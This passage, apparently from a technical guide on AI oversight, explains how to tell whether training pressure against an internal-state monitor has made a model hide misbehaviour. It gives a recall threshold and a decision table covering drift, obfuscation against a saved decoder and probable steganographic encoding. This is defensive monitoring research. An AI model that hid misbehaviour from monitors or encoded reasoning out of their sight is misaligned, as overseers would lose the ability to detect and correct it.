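The developer should decide in advance how large a change will count as evidence of hiding. With numbers like those in the 1,000-case example, if recall fell 10 percentage points more than it did for the control copy, the difference would be roughly three times the sampling error.

If the behaviour persists and recall passes that limit, the safest response is to return to the last checkpoint before the pressure began. This applies even if a new decoder can still read the behaviour, because further pressure might hide it from that decoder too. In the example, going back raises the number of misbehaving cases from 280 to 300 but cuts the number missed from 168 to 30. The developer can then fix whatever rewards the behaviour instead of applying the penalty again.

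| Behaviour, measured without readouts | Saved monitor's recall | Other results | Likely conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls sharply | Steady | Accuracy with no key is steady | The behaviour has mostly gone | Keep the checkpoint and confirm with new problems and a held-out monitor |
| Falls sharply | Any | Accuracy with no key also falls | The model has lost capability | Return to the earlier checkpoint unless the loss is acceptable |
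| Falls | Falls | The remaining cases are ones the monitor already missed | Training removed the visible cases | Stop relying on this monitor and look for the cause of the remaining cases |
| Persists | Falls equally in the control copy | A new decoder restores recall in both copies | The states have drifted | Keep the checkpoint, refit the decoder and record a new baseline |
| Persists | Falls mainly in the pressured copy | A new decoder or probe finds the behaviour | Obfuscation against the saved decoder | Return to the earlier checkpoint and repair the task |
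| Persists | Falls mainly in the pressured copy | New decoders find nothing, but rebuilt states stop the behaviour and equal noise doesn't | Probable steganographic encoding | Return to the earlier checkpoint and don't use clean readouts as evidence of safety |
| Persists | Falls mainly in the pressured copy | No other check finds anything | Hiding is possible but the mechanism is unknown | Return to the earlier checkpoint and keep the pressured copy for study |
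| Too few cases to tell | Uncertain | Monitors disagree | No conclusion yet | Pause the training change and collect more cases |
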